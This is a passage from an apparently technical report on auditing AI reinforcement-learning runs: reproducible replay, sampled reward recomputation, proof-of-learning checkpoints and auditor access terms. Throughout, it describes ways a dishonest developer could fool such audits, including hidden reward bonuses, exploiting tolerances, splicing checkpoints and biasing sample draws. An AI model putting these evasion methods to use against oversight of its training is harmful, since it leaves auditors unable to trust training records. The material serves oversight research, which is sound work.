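Their method trains at a higher precision than the final model needs and rounds the result after each layer. This removes most differences between GPUs, since they start in the last digits. Rounding fails when two GPUs get results on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the developer's GPU computes 0.1499, the auditor's computes 0.1501, and both round to one decimal place. The developer gets 0.1 and the auditor gets 0.2. To prevent this mismatch, the developer records that this value was rounded down, and the auditor's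 software rounds it down too.

The auditor would introduce errors by copying every rounding direction from the developer. If the developer computes 0.1001 and the auditor computes 0.0999, both get 0.1 when rounding to the nearest tenth, but the developer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. If the auditor copied the developer and rounded down, the result would be 0. The software therefore records a direction only if the value is close enough to the rounding boundary.

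Tests on three older NVIDIA GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) produced identical weights for every pair of types. The models were ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, or 20 gigabytes for 1,000 steps, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded directions at each step.

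A dishonest developer could choose those 20 directions to its own advantage, from about a million combinations per step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the developer little power, because every combination still uses the correct data and settings, and the resulting models differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. They did not test training spread across many GPUs or reinforcement learning, where the method would also have to cover response generation.

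### Exact equality and agreement within a tolerance

If a training computation can be repeated exactly, the auditor can require an identical result. The developer publishes a hash of its result, and the auditor repeats the computation and checks that the hashes match. Nobody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. But a new driver or library version can cause a mismatch even when both parties are honest, and the hashes don't show how large the difference is. The auditor then needs the underlying numbers to investigate.

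If exact repetition is too expensive, the auditor can accept any result within a tolerance τ of the recorded one. Hatta suggests that developers declare a "reproducibility budget" in advance, stating the permitted numerical difference and the statistical test for checking it. For language models, the auditor should feed the recorded tokens back into the model and compare their probabilities instead of generating new text. This way, a small difference at one token can't change the words that follow.

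An auditor who accepts any reward within a tolerance τ of the recorded value will miss differences smaller than τ, which group normalisation can magnify when responses otherwise tie. If τ is 0.01, an undisclosed bonus of 0.005 passes the check and can still determine which of the tied responses the update favours.

A limit on the average difference would also miss the hidden term, because its bonus is rare and barely changes the mean reward. A limit on the largest difference would catch the bonus, but it works badly for token probabilities. Even without tampering, engines can assign a single token probabilities that differ by a factor of 2.7, so the limit would have to allow differences that large.

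Small deviations can also add up over many steps. If unintentional rounding errors point in random directions, 1,000 errors of size τ typically combine to about 32τ. A developer that pushes the weights in the same direction at every step can move them by 1,000τ without ever exceeding the tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that exploited tolerances like this to forge training records in schemes that compare weights approximately.

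The auditor should therefore base τ on repeated honest runs, preferably ones it carries out independently, because a developer with something to hide benefits from a noisy setup. The auditor can also require exact matches for some parts of the computation and allow a tolerance for others. Checking a mathematical answer against a stored solution and adding up weighted components should give the same result every time, so these need no tolerance. Token probabilities and scores from model graders may need one.

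Even an exact match shows only that the auditor repeated the recorded computation. In the *changed weight* case, an auditor who repeats an update with the disclosed length weight of 0.2 will soon find a mismatch, because the run used 0.02. In the *leaked input* case, rerunning the developer's stored code passes the same reasoning to the grader and reproduces the faulty reward exactly. Rerunning stored code that contains a *hidden term* also reproduces the recorded result exactly. In the *undeclared steps* case, every recorded step matches, but the auditor learns nothing about the training that followed.

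### Tools, outside graders and asynchronous training

Fixed kernels have no effect on inputs that come from outside the computation. If the policy searches the web during an episode, the results may differ a week later. If it runs a program with a ten-second limit, a busy machine can turn a pass into a timeout and change the correctness score from 1 to 0. The developer can record each tool's output so that the auditor can replay it. The repeat is then exact, but the auditor has to trust the recording or find a way to check it.

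A grader run by another company causes similar difficulties. The company may update its model under the same name, and it processes the developer's requests in batches with those of other customers. A developer that runs the grader itself can keep the version fixed and use a batch-invariant engine. Otherwise, the auditor can replay the recorded scores but can't show that the grader would produce the same scores again.

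Large runs are often asynchronous, meaning the rollout engine keeps generating responses while the training engine updates the weights. The training engine takes whichever episodes are ready, so a brief network delay can move an episode into a later batch or cause the software to discard it. The rollout engine may also load new weights partway through a response, so that the first 3,000 tokens, for example, come from one version of the policy and the rest from the next.

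To make such a run repeatable, the developer has to record the order in which episodes and weight updates arrived, which episodes went into each batch, and the token at which each new version of the weights took effect. The auditor can then replay the episodes and updates in that order, even if they would arrive in a different order on the auditor's machines. Without this record, the auditor can still repeat a single update from a saved batch and checkpoint, but can't reproduce how the run assembled that batch.

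## Recomputing rewards on sampled batches

Rescoring a recorded response takes much less compute than repeating the training step it belonged to, and it gives the auditor a reward that the developer didn't calculate. The auditor only needs to rescore a random sample of episodes, but detecting rarer mismatches requires a larger sample.

### The protocol

The developer first combines all the run's episode records into one Merkle root and publishes it. The auditor then picks episodes at random, and the developer hands over each record with the hashes that connect it to the root. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes the same order for training in general, with the developer committing to its batches in a hash tree before the verifier chooses which to check. It argues for checking only a sample because checking everything may take too much computing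 power and the developer may not want to reveal all its data.

The choice of episodes has to depend on a random value that didn't exist when the developer published the root. The auditor can roll dice, or use the next value from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random number at fixed times. With N episodes and a random value R, the j-th draw is

index_j = H(root, R, j) mod N

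where H is the hash function. Anyone can repeat this calculation later to confirm that the auditor didn't pick the episodes by hand.

If the sample were chosen using the root alone, without R, the developer could change the salt in one record, see which episodes the new root selects, and repeat until the sample contained no faulty ones. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, 100 draws miss them all about once in 4,200 attempts, so an ordinary computer would find a suitable root within seconds.

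For each sampled episode, the auditor asks for the whole group of responses, because the advantages depend on all of them. The auditor checks the hashes, builds each grader's input from the fields that the disclosure allows, and runs the disclosed code and graders. The auditor then compares the resulting components, totals and advantages with the record. In the changed-weight case, rescoring response 2 gives a total of 1.00 and an advantage of 0.76, while the record has 1.18 and 0.87. If the auditor reused the developer's stored grader inputs, any forbidden field in them would affect the score again, and the results would match the record.

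When the policy operates software during an episode, its written response is often not enough to rescore the episode. *Trace2World* (2026), which builds simulated apps for training agents, calculates the reward from the state of the app's data. It ties every score to the starting state, the evaluator's version, the random seed, the history of retries and the rule for combining results. An auditor needs all of these. For example, if an episode ran three times and the last score was kept, an auditor who scored only the first attempt could get a different reward even though the record is honest.

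In a small, fully deterministic environment, the auditor can check every episode. The verifier in *Auditability Is Not One Property* repeats each recorded action from the recorded seed and requires the resulting state and reward to match exactly. The paper treats a match as proof that the logged trace is the one that ran. That conclusion is too strong if the developer may be dishonest, because the developer could generate and log a trace in the same environment without ever training on it.

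### How many episodes to draw

Suppose a fraction f of the episodes contains a mismatch. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of drawing at least one affected episode is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95 percent chance, (1 − f)^n has to equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, so the auditor needs about 3/f draws.

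| Share of episodes affected | 100 draws | 3,000 draws | 30,000 draws | Draws for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 95% | Over 99.99% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 26% | 95% | 29,956 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the run, so a sample of 3,000 episodes is as informative about a run of 4 billion as about the 4.1 million in the earlier example. If all 3,000 match, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the mismatch affects less than about 0.1 percent of episodes. In the example run, that could still be about 4,100 episodes.

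These probabilities hold only if the records are complete, because the auditor can't draw an episode that the developer left out of the tree. So the auditor has to count the records before drawing any. A record that the developer can't or won't open should count as a mismatch, unless the developer logged its deletion before the draw.

The formula also assumes that the mismatch is visible in every affected episode. If it is visible in only a fraction v of them, f becomes f × v. Suppose a leak reaches 8 percent of episodes but changes the score in only 1 percent of those. The visible share is then 0.08 percent, and the auditor needs about 3,700 draws instead of 36.

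Opening whole groups gives the auditor more episodes to check, but they aren't independent draws. If a fault affects every response to a prompt, checking all eight responses in a group of eight is no more likely to find it than checking one.

### Dividing the draws between environments and stages

Faults are often concentrated in a few environments, as Anthropic's leak was. The auditor can therefore treat each environment as a separate stratum, with its own share of affected episodes f_h and its own number of draws n_h. The probability of detection becomes

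P = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_h)^(n_h)

Suppose a run has 147 environments, the number in *Avalon-M1*, and a bug affects every episode in one environment that supplies 0.1 percent of all episodes. Sampling at random from the whole run would take about 3,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of finding the bug. Sampling five episodes from each environment would take 735 and be certain to find it.

Sampling the same number of episodes from each environment works badly when a fault is rare within a large environment. If coding supplies half the episodes and 0.2 percent of coding episodes contain a hidden bonus, a sample of five coding episodes has a 1 percent chance of including one with the bonus. The auditor should draw a minimum number of episodes from every environment and distribute the rest in proportion to each environment's size.

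The same applies to stages of training. Redwood Research suggests focusing some of the audit on especially influential parts of training, such as the end of the run, where the rarer Opus 4.6 error was concentrated. If 0.01 percent of all episodes were affected and all of them fell in the last hundredth of the run, 1 percent of the episodes in that stretch would be affected. About 300 draws from it would be as likely to include an affected episode as 30,000 from the whole run.

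Sampling episodes at different rates across environments distorts estimates of how common mismatches are. The usual correction, which *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) discusses for checks on reward hacking during training, counts each mismatch as 1 divided by the probability of drawing that episode. Suppose the auditor finds 1 mismatch in 100 draws from an environment of 2 million episodes, and 10 in 20 draws from one of 4,000. The raw rate is 11 in 120, or 9 percent. But the mismatch from the larger environment represents 20,000 episodes and each of the others represents 200, so the corrected estimate is 22,000 out of 2,004,000, or 1.1 percent.

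An auditor can also search for suspicious episodes directly. The *Avalon-M1* researchers looked for sessions with more than one final result and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the work that the grader had scored and checked what it did. These searches can find rare faults that 3,000 random draws would miss, but an auditor who finds nothing can't use that result to estimate the probability that the rest of the run is clean.

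### Inspecting inputs and changing one field

According to Redwood Research, inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function or reward model would probably have caught Anthropic's 8 percent error. The formula supports this, since such a sample would contain about eight affected inputs on average. But Redwood adds that the inspector would have to know that graders weren't supposed to receive the model's reasoning. Someone who didn't know could read all eight without noticing the error. The error would also be harder to find before training any production model, because the developer might not yet have a representative sample of its environments.

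Redwood also proposes a counterfactual test. It works like the earlier test with dummy episodes, but uses real episodes and compares rewards instead of grader inputs. The auditor takes a random recorded episode, changes only the chain of thought, reruns the reward function and checks whether the reward changes. In the leaked-input case, replacing the reasoning behind response 2 with neutral text might lower its preference score from 0.6 to 0.4 and its reward from 1.10 to 1.00.

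The auditor has to run this test on the developer's grading code. New code written from the disclosure wouldn't contain the leak, so it would always pass.

Because the episodes are real, the test may find leaks that dummy episodes don't trigger. The same method works for any other excluded field, such as a user's name.

However, a grader can receive the reasoning and still give the same score after the reasoning is replaced. The result also depends on the replacement text. Swapping one bland passage for another might not change the score, but adding a sentence in which the model admits to guessing might lower it considerably. The auditor should therefore try several replacements and also inspect some of the grader's inputs.

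### Graders whose scores vary

If a model grader's scores vary between runs, the auditor has to measure the variation before treating a difference as a mismatch.

Suppose the preference score for the same response varies between scorings with a standard deviation of 0.05. The auditor scores each response ten times and compares the average with the recorded score. In an honest run, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 0.052. If the variation is normally distributed, a tolerance of three standard deviations, or 0.16, gives a false alarm in 0.27 percent of episodes, or about eight of 3,000 sampled episodes.

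To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, the auditor would need a tolerance of about 0.23. The leak changes response 2's preference score by only 0.2, so most episodes with a leak of that size would pass. But 8 percent of 3,000 draws is 240 episodes, and random variation would push around 70 of those past the tolerance.

Averages can reveal smaller effects. If the leak raised the affected scores by only 0.05, almost none would exceed the tolerance, but the recorded scores in the sample would average 0.004 higher than the recomputed ones, about four times the standard error. A small change in the grader's software could produce the same shift, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on episodes known to be unaffected by the leak. Both sides should agree on the tolerance before the draw, because afterwards the developer may have a reason to argue for a wider one.

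Pass-or-fail graders need larger samples because a single disagreement gives little information. Redwood Research supposed a 3 percent disagreement rate for OpenAI's graders. If the auditor knew that this was the normal rate, they would need about 3,600 episodes to detect an increase of 1 percentage point with 95 percent reliability and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting an increase of 0.1 percentage points would take about 320,000 episodes, over a hundred times as many as with an exact grader.

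Scoring the disagreements again can reduce this number. Many honest disagreements involve borderline responses, which pass on some repeats and fail on others. If a response was recorded as a pass but then fails twenty times in a row, the disagreement needs a better explanation.

The auditor also needs the original grader model, since even a better one would give scores that differ from the recorded ones for reasons unrelated to the configuration. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) considered five models as training graders, including gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are public, and GPT-4.1 Mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Anyone can keep a copy of a public model, but outsiders can no longer check the scores with a hosted one if its provider withdraws it.

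### Cost per episode

The work needed to rescore an episode depends mostly on the grader. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trains a model on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts, and uses GPT-5-mini to judge each criterion. If every criterion needs its own call, grading one episode takes 10 to 40 calls.

The estimates below assume 25 calls, each with 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. They also assume that processor time costs $0.05 per core-hour. The last column covers 3,000 draws, with all eight responses in each group scored.

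| Grader | Work per episode | Cost per episode | Cost of 3,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 0.01 seconds on one core | Negligible | Under a cent |
| Software tests | 2 minutes on four cores | 0.7 cents | $160 |
| Model with 25 criteria | 25 calls | 2.3 cents | $540 |
| Same model, ten repeats | 250 calls | 23 cents | $5,400 |

A sample of 30,000 groups costs ten times as much, or $54,000 in the most expensive case. Human inspection is slower. At three minutes each, a person needs five hours to read 100 grader inputs and 150 hours to read 3,000. Engineers may also need several weeks to get old environments running again, which could easily cost more than the computation.

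### Access to code, graders and records

An outside auditor needs to see the reward code, run the graders and read private episodes. A 2026 pilot at OpenAI suggests what conditions a leading developer might accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review the company's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

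OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the groups had no right to disclose those redactions on their own.

An auditor could recompute rewards under similar conditions. The root and the random value can come from outside, and the public result can be little more than counts of the episodes the auditor drew, opened and matched. The parties should agree beforehand that the developer can't redact those counts. Working on the developer's devices is a bigger problem, because someone could alter the comparison program to report matches that didn't occur. The auditor should be allowed to bring their own program or at least work through some episodes by hand.

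In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to assessments by METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, checkpoints, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. According to the announcement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR gets access to episodes and checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Apollo's publication terms improve on the pilot's, since OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

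Other terms would weaken a random draw. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. An auditor recomputing rewards would have to count withheld episodes as unopened records. METR had argued in October that independent researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that external evaluators often get too little time, as well as limited access and information.

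Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes ways to reduce the risk to developers. Training data is mainly valuable in bulk, so the developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. An algorithm or data source may be described in a few sentences, and confidentiality agreements usually protect that kind of information. A developer that has already published its reward configuration has fewer such secrets to protect, but the auditor may still need to know other details, such as the batch size or how the developer handles failed episodes.

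Apollo suggests starting with a narrow part of a run or with an outdated run. Either would be useful for testing the method, but if the developer chooses which part to open, the auditor can't generalise to the rest. Apollo also proposes that the developer run the assessor's grading prompts and report the scores. This protects the data, but the auditor has to trust the developer's account. Apollo expects that assessors could work during training, so the audit wouldn't delay a release.

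### Correct rewards that the update doesn't use

Even if every recomputed reward matches the record, the trainer may have used a different one. Developers sometimes have good reasons to change rewards after grading. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a system that ranks solutions to coding tasks and adjusts their advantages according to quality. If a ranking is unusable, for instance because it omits a passing solution, the system uses the original advantages. If a solution relied on a leaked answer, the system sets its reward to zero and recalculates the group's statistics.

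Suppose this happened to response 2 in the worked example. The formula gives a reward of 1.00, but the update uses 0. Response 2's advantage falls from 0.76 to −0.84, and response 3's rises from −0.76 to −0.21. The auditor can reproduce these numbers only if the disclosure includes the rule and the record shows where the software applied it.

A dishonest developer could also keep an accurate set of graded episodes but train on different rewards. Recomputing rewards can't detect this, because it doesn't examine the model's weights. The auditor would have to rerun some of the updates from saved checkpoints, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes.

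### The four test cases

In the *changed weight* case, the total for every episode with a length penalty above zero differs from what the disclosed formula gives. If three-quarters of episodes have such a penalty, as in the worked example, four draws have a 99.6 percent chance of including at least one. The auditor still misses the change if the logging function recalculated the totals from the stored configuration.

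For the *leaked input*, 100 draws almost certainly include an affected episode. The auditor can recognise the leak by reading the grader inputs, and can often detect it by changing the reasoning or by scoring the response from the disclosed fields alone.

For the *hidden term*, the auditor needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95 percent chance of including an affected episode. If the bonus is in a separate grading service, the auditor also needs an independent copy of the disclosed grader, because calling the developer's service would add the bonus again. With that copy, the auditor can detect even the bonus of 0.3 that looked ordinary in the log, because it raises the preference score by 0.6, far more than the tolerance of 0.23. If the grader only passes or fails responses and is inconsistent, a bonus this rare could go unnoticed among the normal disagreements.

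The *undeclared steps* stay hidden however many episodes the auditor draws, because the committed records contain no episodes from the further training.

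## Proof-of-learning: re-executing the weight updates

An auditor who has recomputed the rewards knows what the graders should have given, but not whether the training software used those rewards. To find out, the auditor can load a saved checkpoint, repeat some of the weight updates and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Proof-of-learning is a record of the checkpoints and batches needed for this check.

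### The 2021 scheme

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) partly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights but not the training history, which should take a lot of computation to fake. The researchers also intended the scheme for checking work that a model's owner gives to untrusted machines.

The developer saves the weights every k steps. For each step, it also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the record for the auditor, signs it and publishes it.

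To check a segment of k steps, the auditor loads the checkpoint W_t, runs the updates on the recorded batches and gets a result W′_{t+k}. The segment passes if

d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for rounding differences. The tolerance has to exceed the largest error in honest repeats, but stay below the distance between two models that separate parties trained from different starting weights.

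The auditor must re-execute training in short segments, restarting each from the developer's checkpoint, so that errors have less time to grow. In a test on a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, repeating single steps gave errors of about 0.1 percent of the distance between separately trained models. Repeating the whole run from its starting weights gave an error of about 96 percent of that distance.

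Jia and colleagues save further work by checking only the largest updates in each pass through the data, where they expect a forger's errors to be easiest to detect. This suits ownership disputes better than reward audits, because a developer that hides its reward configuration has actually trained the model, and a different length weight needn't produce unusually large updates. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that proof-of-learning only has to withstand cheats who use less computation than the original run. Such a developer might be willing to use more. The auditor should therefore draw at least some segments at random.

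### What a reinforcement learning record needs

A record of supervised training can identify examples by batch index because they existed before the run. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its responses during the run, so the record has to contain those responses and everything used to compute the weight updates from them.

| Record | Use in the repeated update |
|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and tool outputs | The texts whose probabilities the update changes |
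| Token probabilities under the older policy | The ratio ρ, which determines when clipping applies |
| Component scores and total rewards | The advantages |
| Advantages and the normalisation rule | The direction and strength of each response's effect |
| Reference model and current KL coefficient | The KL penalty |
| Weights, optimiser state, schedule position and random-number state | The starting point |

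The checkpoint in the last row includes more than the weights because, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *ReplayAudit*, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the learning-rate schedule also affect the next weight update.

The auditor should first repeat the update with the recorded rewards. If the result matches exactly, the log contains the rewards that the trainer used in that segment. The auditor can then check those rewards against the disclosed formula and rescore the responses. Keeping these checks separate helps when a model grader's scores vary. If the auditor used new scores in the update, small differences in grading would change the weights and make an exact match impossible, even if the trainer reported its rewards honestly.

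### Checks in decentralised reinforcement learning

The closest published schemes for language models come from decentralised training, where the organiser of a run uses other people's machines. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in *INTELLECT-2*. Outside workers generated responses, and trusted central machines computed the weight updates.

Each worker stored a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1 percent. A trusted validator then fed the finished response through the model and compared the values. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the response, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. The check tolerates rounding differences between GPUs and detects workers who use a version of the model that needs less computation. Validators also checked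 that workers hadn't ended responses too early to save computation.

The checks on rewards were much weaker, requiring only that rewards and advantages fall within preset bounds. The formula in the worked example can produce any reward between −0.2 and 1.5. The *changed weight* gives response 2 a reward of 1.18 instead of 1.00, and the *hidden term* gives response 4 a reward of 0.60 instead of 0.10. Both would therefore pass.

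*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check on responses called grail Proof. It stores a four-byte fingerprint for every token so that workers can't submit responses from an outdated or altered checkpoint. An auditor could use either method to confirm that the responses in a developer's log came from the stated version of the policy, although both were designed to protect the organiser from its workers rather than to check the organiser itself.

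The replay in *Auditability Is Not One Property* and the receipts in *FSPO*, both described earlier, don't repeat any weight updates either. None of these schemes shows that a language model's weight updates followed from a declared reward, and apparently no other published reinforcement learning scheme does, although methods for supervised training could be adapted to do so.

### How far a changed reward moves the weights

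If the developer's software isn't exactly repeatable, the auditor has to know how much a false reward would change the result. Choi and colleagues use a relative error that compares the mismatch with the distance covered by the segment:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W is the developer's recorded result, and Ŵ is the auditor's result. An error of 0.09 means the two results differ by 9 percent of the average distance the weights moved.

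Suppose the log lists a length weight of 0.2, but the trainer used 0.02. In the worked example, the logged weight gives advantages of (1.19, 0.76, −0.76, −1.19), while the weight the trainer used gives (1.08, 0.87, −0.69, −1.26). The difference between these vectors is about (−0.11, 0.11, 0.07, −0.07), which has a norm of √(0.11² + 0.11² + 0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.18. The first vector has a norm of 2, so the change is about 9 percent.

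For a simple update without clipping or a KL penalty, the change in the weights is proportional to

A₁g₁ + A₂g₂ + A₃g₃ + A₄g₄

where g_i is the gradient of response i, the direction in which the weights have to move to make that response more likely. If the four gradients have similar lengths and unrelated directions, the update also changes by about 9 percent. A relative tolerance well below 0.09 can then expose the false weight.

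Real gradients may be related. Suppose the two correct responses have the same gradient, and so do the two incorrect ones. Response 1 loses almost exactly as much advantage as response 2 gains, and the same happens between responses 3 and 4, so the difference in the update falls from 9 percent to less than 0.02 percent. This is an extreme case, but it shows that an auditor can't calculate a safe tolerance from the advantages alone. A better method is to run some segments with each weight and measure the difference.

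The optimiser can also make a single step less informative. Adam usually combines 10 percent of the new gradient with 90 percent of its running average. If successive gradients are unrelated, a 9 percent change in the new gradient changes the first repeated update by only about 4 percent. Over a longer segment, the difference approaches 9 percent as the older gradients lose their influence. But rounding errors also grow with the length of the segment, so the auditor has to balance them against the larger difference.

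The hidden term is harder to detect than the changed weight when the check allows a tolerance. A batch of 4,096 episodes contains about four with the bonus. If each belongs to a group like the one in the example, the bonus changes that group's advantages by 46 percent, but changes the advantages across the whole batch by only about 3 percent. A check with a 5 percent tolerance would probably detect the changed weight but miss the hidden term.

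### SciCheck's tests

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how well re-execution detects dishonest runs. They tested three kinds of small neural network: a classifier for physics data, an image classifier and a network that reconstructs images of handwritten digits. The models had about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The experiments covered 2,700 training runs, none of which used reinforcement learning.

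In their system, the person training the model publishes the dataset and settings before the run and commits to checkpoints during it. The verifier trains a separate reference model and uses it to build a statistical detector for unusual gradients in the submitted run. The verifier also re-executes ten randomly drawn segments of 50 steps each.

The researchers produced dishonest runs by reversing the signs of some gradients, corrupting some of the training data, or skipping the last part of training and copying earlier statistics with added noise. The combined checks had F1 scores of 0.966 on the physics classifier, 0.906 on the image classifier and 0.976 on the digit network. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of dishonest runs caught with the share of rejections that were justified. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. The system rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs on the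 image classifier and none on the other two.

The system caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, even when only 10 percent of the data was corrupt. This is encouraging for the changed weight case, where the training signal is also wrong throughout the run. Fabricated training was harder to detect. The system accepted 31 to 47 percent of the runs in which the last tenth of training was fake, 2 to 4 percent when three-tenths was fake, and none when half was fake.

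Re-execution accounted for most of this success. None of the statistical detectors tested could separate fabricated runs from honest ones. Given one of each, they rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, little better than chance.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mainly because the verifier had to train the reference model. Re-executing the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. An auditor who doesn't use the statistical detector could avoid much of this work, but would still need some honest segments to set the tolerance.

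The tolerances on the image classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because its GPU operations weren't exactly repeatable. At 0.84, a false length weight that changes the result by 9 percent would pass easily. In one run, a segment missing 15 of its 50 steps still passed, with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65.

### Making false records harder to produce

Nguyen and colleagues note that later work found ways to use fewer resources than honest training and still produce records that pass proof-of-learning checks. A developer can make its own record more credible by committing to it during the run, letting the auditor choose segments to check that the developer can't predict, and making the updates exactly repeatable.

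If the developer publishes a Merkle root of its checkpoints every hour, it can't invent a history that leads to the final weights after training ends. SciCheck's design has one commitment per epoch, which also saves storage because the developer can delete the segments that the verifier doesn't draw. This reduced peak storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping every checkpoint would require.

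However, the timing of the draws matters. If the auditor promises to check exactly ten segments and reveals them as the run proceeds, the developer can falsify the rest without risk once it has seen all ten. The auditor can instead decide on each segment independently, with a fixed probability, so that the developer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones. The auditor could also wait to draw segments until the developer has committed to the whole run, but then the developer has to keep every checkpoint.

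ReplayAudit starts checking only after the whole training record is complete. Xia and colleagues built it for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a language model. They tested it on a 100-step training run of a model with 7 billion parameters, for which they had planned a false loss value, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update. After the record was sealed against changes, the software picked ten steps at random to repeat. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the record gave an update size of zero and the repeat gave 0.085. Separate, targeted checks found the other two faults. Training took about 363 seconds and the random audit about 145 seconds, but the audit stopped at the first mismatch and so covered only eight of the ten steps.

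The researchers also tested whether an auditor can save time by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or update sizes. On a smaller model, this reduced audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests where some steps used four times the agreed learning rate. When the fault was a skipped update, it increased audit time by 38 percent, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. The researchers knew the faults when they chose the sample sizes for these comparisons, but a real auditor wouldn't. The method would probably help little if a reward weight was wrong from the first step, since every step would be affected and none would stand out.

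Exact comparison removes the need for a tolerance. Using fixed GPU operations like those described earlier, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every result matched bit for bit. The auditor needed the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. The experiments fine-tuned only a small set of added weights on fixed texts, so they don't show that a full reinforcement learning run would be as easy to repeat.

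*OPEN-1B* (2026) extends exact repetition to a complete pretraining run, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Its developers released the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on several types of processor, including CPUs, and get identical weights. This exactness made the main matrix calculations several times slower than in a standard setup.

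### A continuous chain of checkpoints

Even if every sampled segment is genuine, the segments may not belong to the released model, because a developer could commit to segments from an honest run and release a model from a different run. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck, as described, doesn't prevent this, and they leave a fix to a future version.

The remedy needs only hashes. Each segment must start from the exact checkpoint at which the previous one ended:

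start hash of segment j + 1 = end hash of segment j

The first segment must start from the disclosed starting model, and the weights at the end of the last segment must match the released model. The start and end hashes should cover the optimiser's state as well as the weights, or the developer could alter that state between segments. If the developer converts the weights to a more compact format before release, the auditor has to repeat the conversion before comparing the final weights with the released ones.

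Reinforcement learning usually starts from an already trained model, so this chain covers only part of the model's history. Jia and colleagues propose that the starting model have its own proof-of-learning, and so on back to random weights. For an audit of the reward configuration, it may be enough to fix the hash of the starting model and disclose what is known about its earlier training.

A continuous chain of hashes can still contain a false segment. Choi and colleagues describe an attack in which the developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. If the record claims that ordinary training led from the first run's checkpoint to the second's, all the hashes connect, but re-executing that segment gives a different result. An auditor who re-executes ten of 100 segments, chosen at random, has only a 10 percent chance of picking the false one.

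The auditor can improve these odds by comparing how far the weights move in every segment. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, the join appeared as an abrupt jump. The developer can disguise the jump by inserting invented checkpoints between the two runs. In supervised training, another test that also takes little compute can help detect them, because a model usually fits the examples it has just seen better than other examples, and the invented checkpoints lacked this pattern. A similar test for reinforcement learning might check whether responses with positive advantages became more likely, but it would probably miss the changed weight in the example, where no advantage changes sign.

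Even in supervised training, these tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, according to Choi and colleagues. An auditor concerned about undeclared training should always re-execute the last segment and any segment in which the weights moved unusually far.

### Committing to the random seed

A developer can influence training through the choice and order of the data without changing any declared setting. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate the random seed from the data:

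s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_n) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function, each d is a training example, ∘ joins the values, and s_rand is a number the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer changes a single character in one example, both change completely. This makes it very hard to find a false dataset whose prescribed order also fits the recorded checkpoints.

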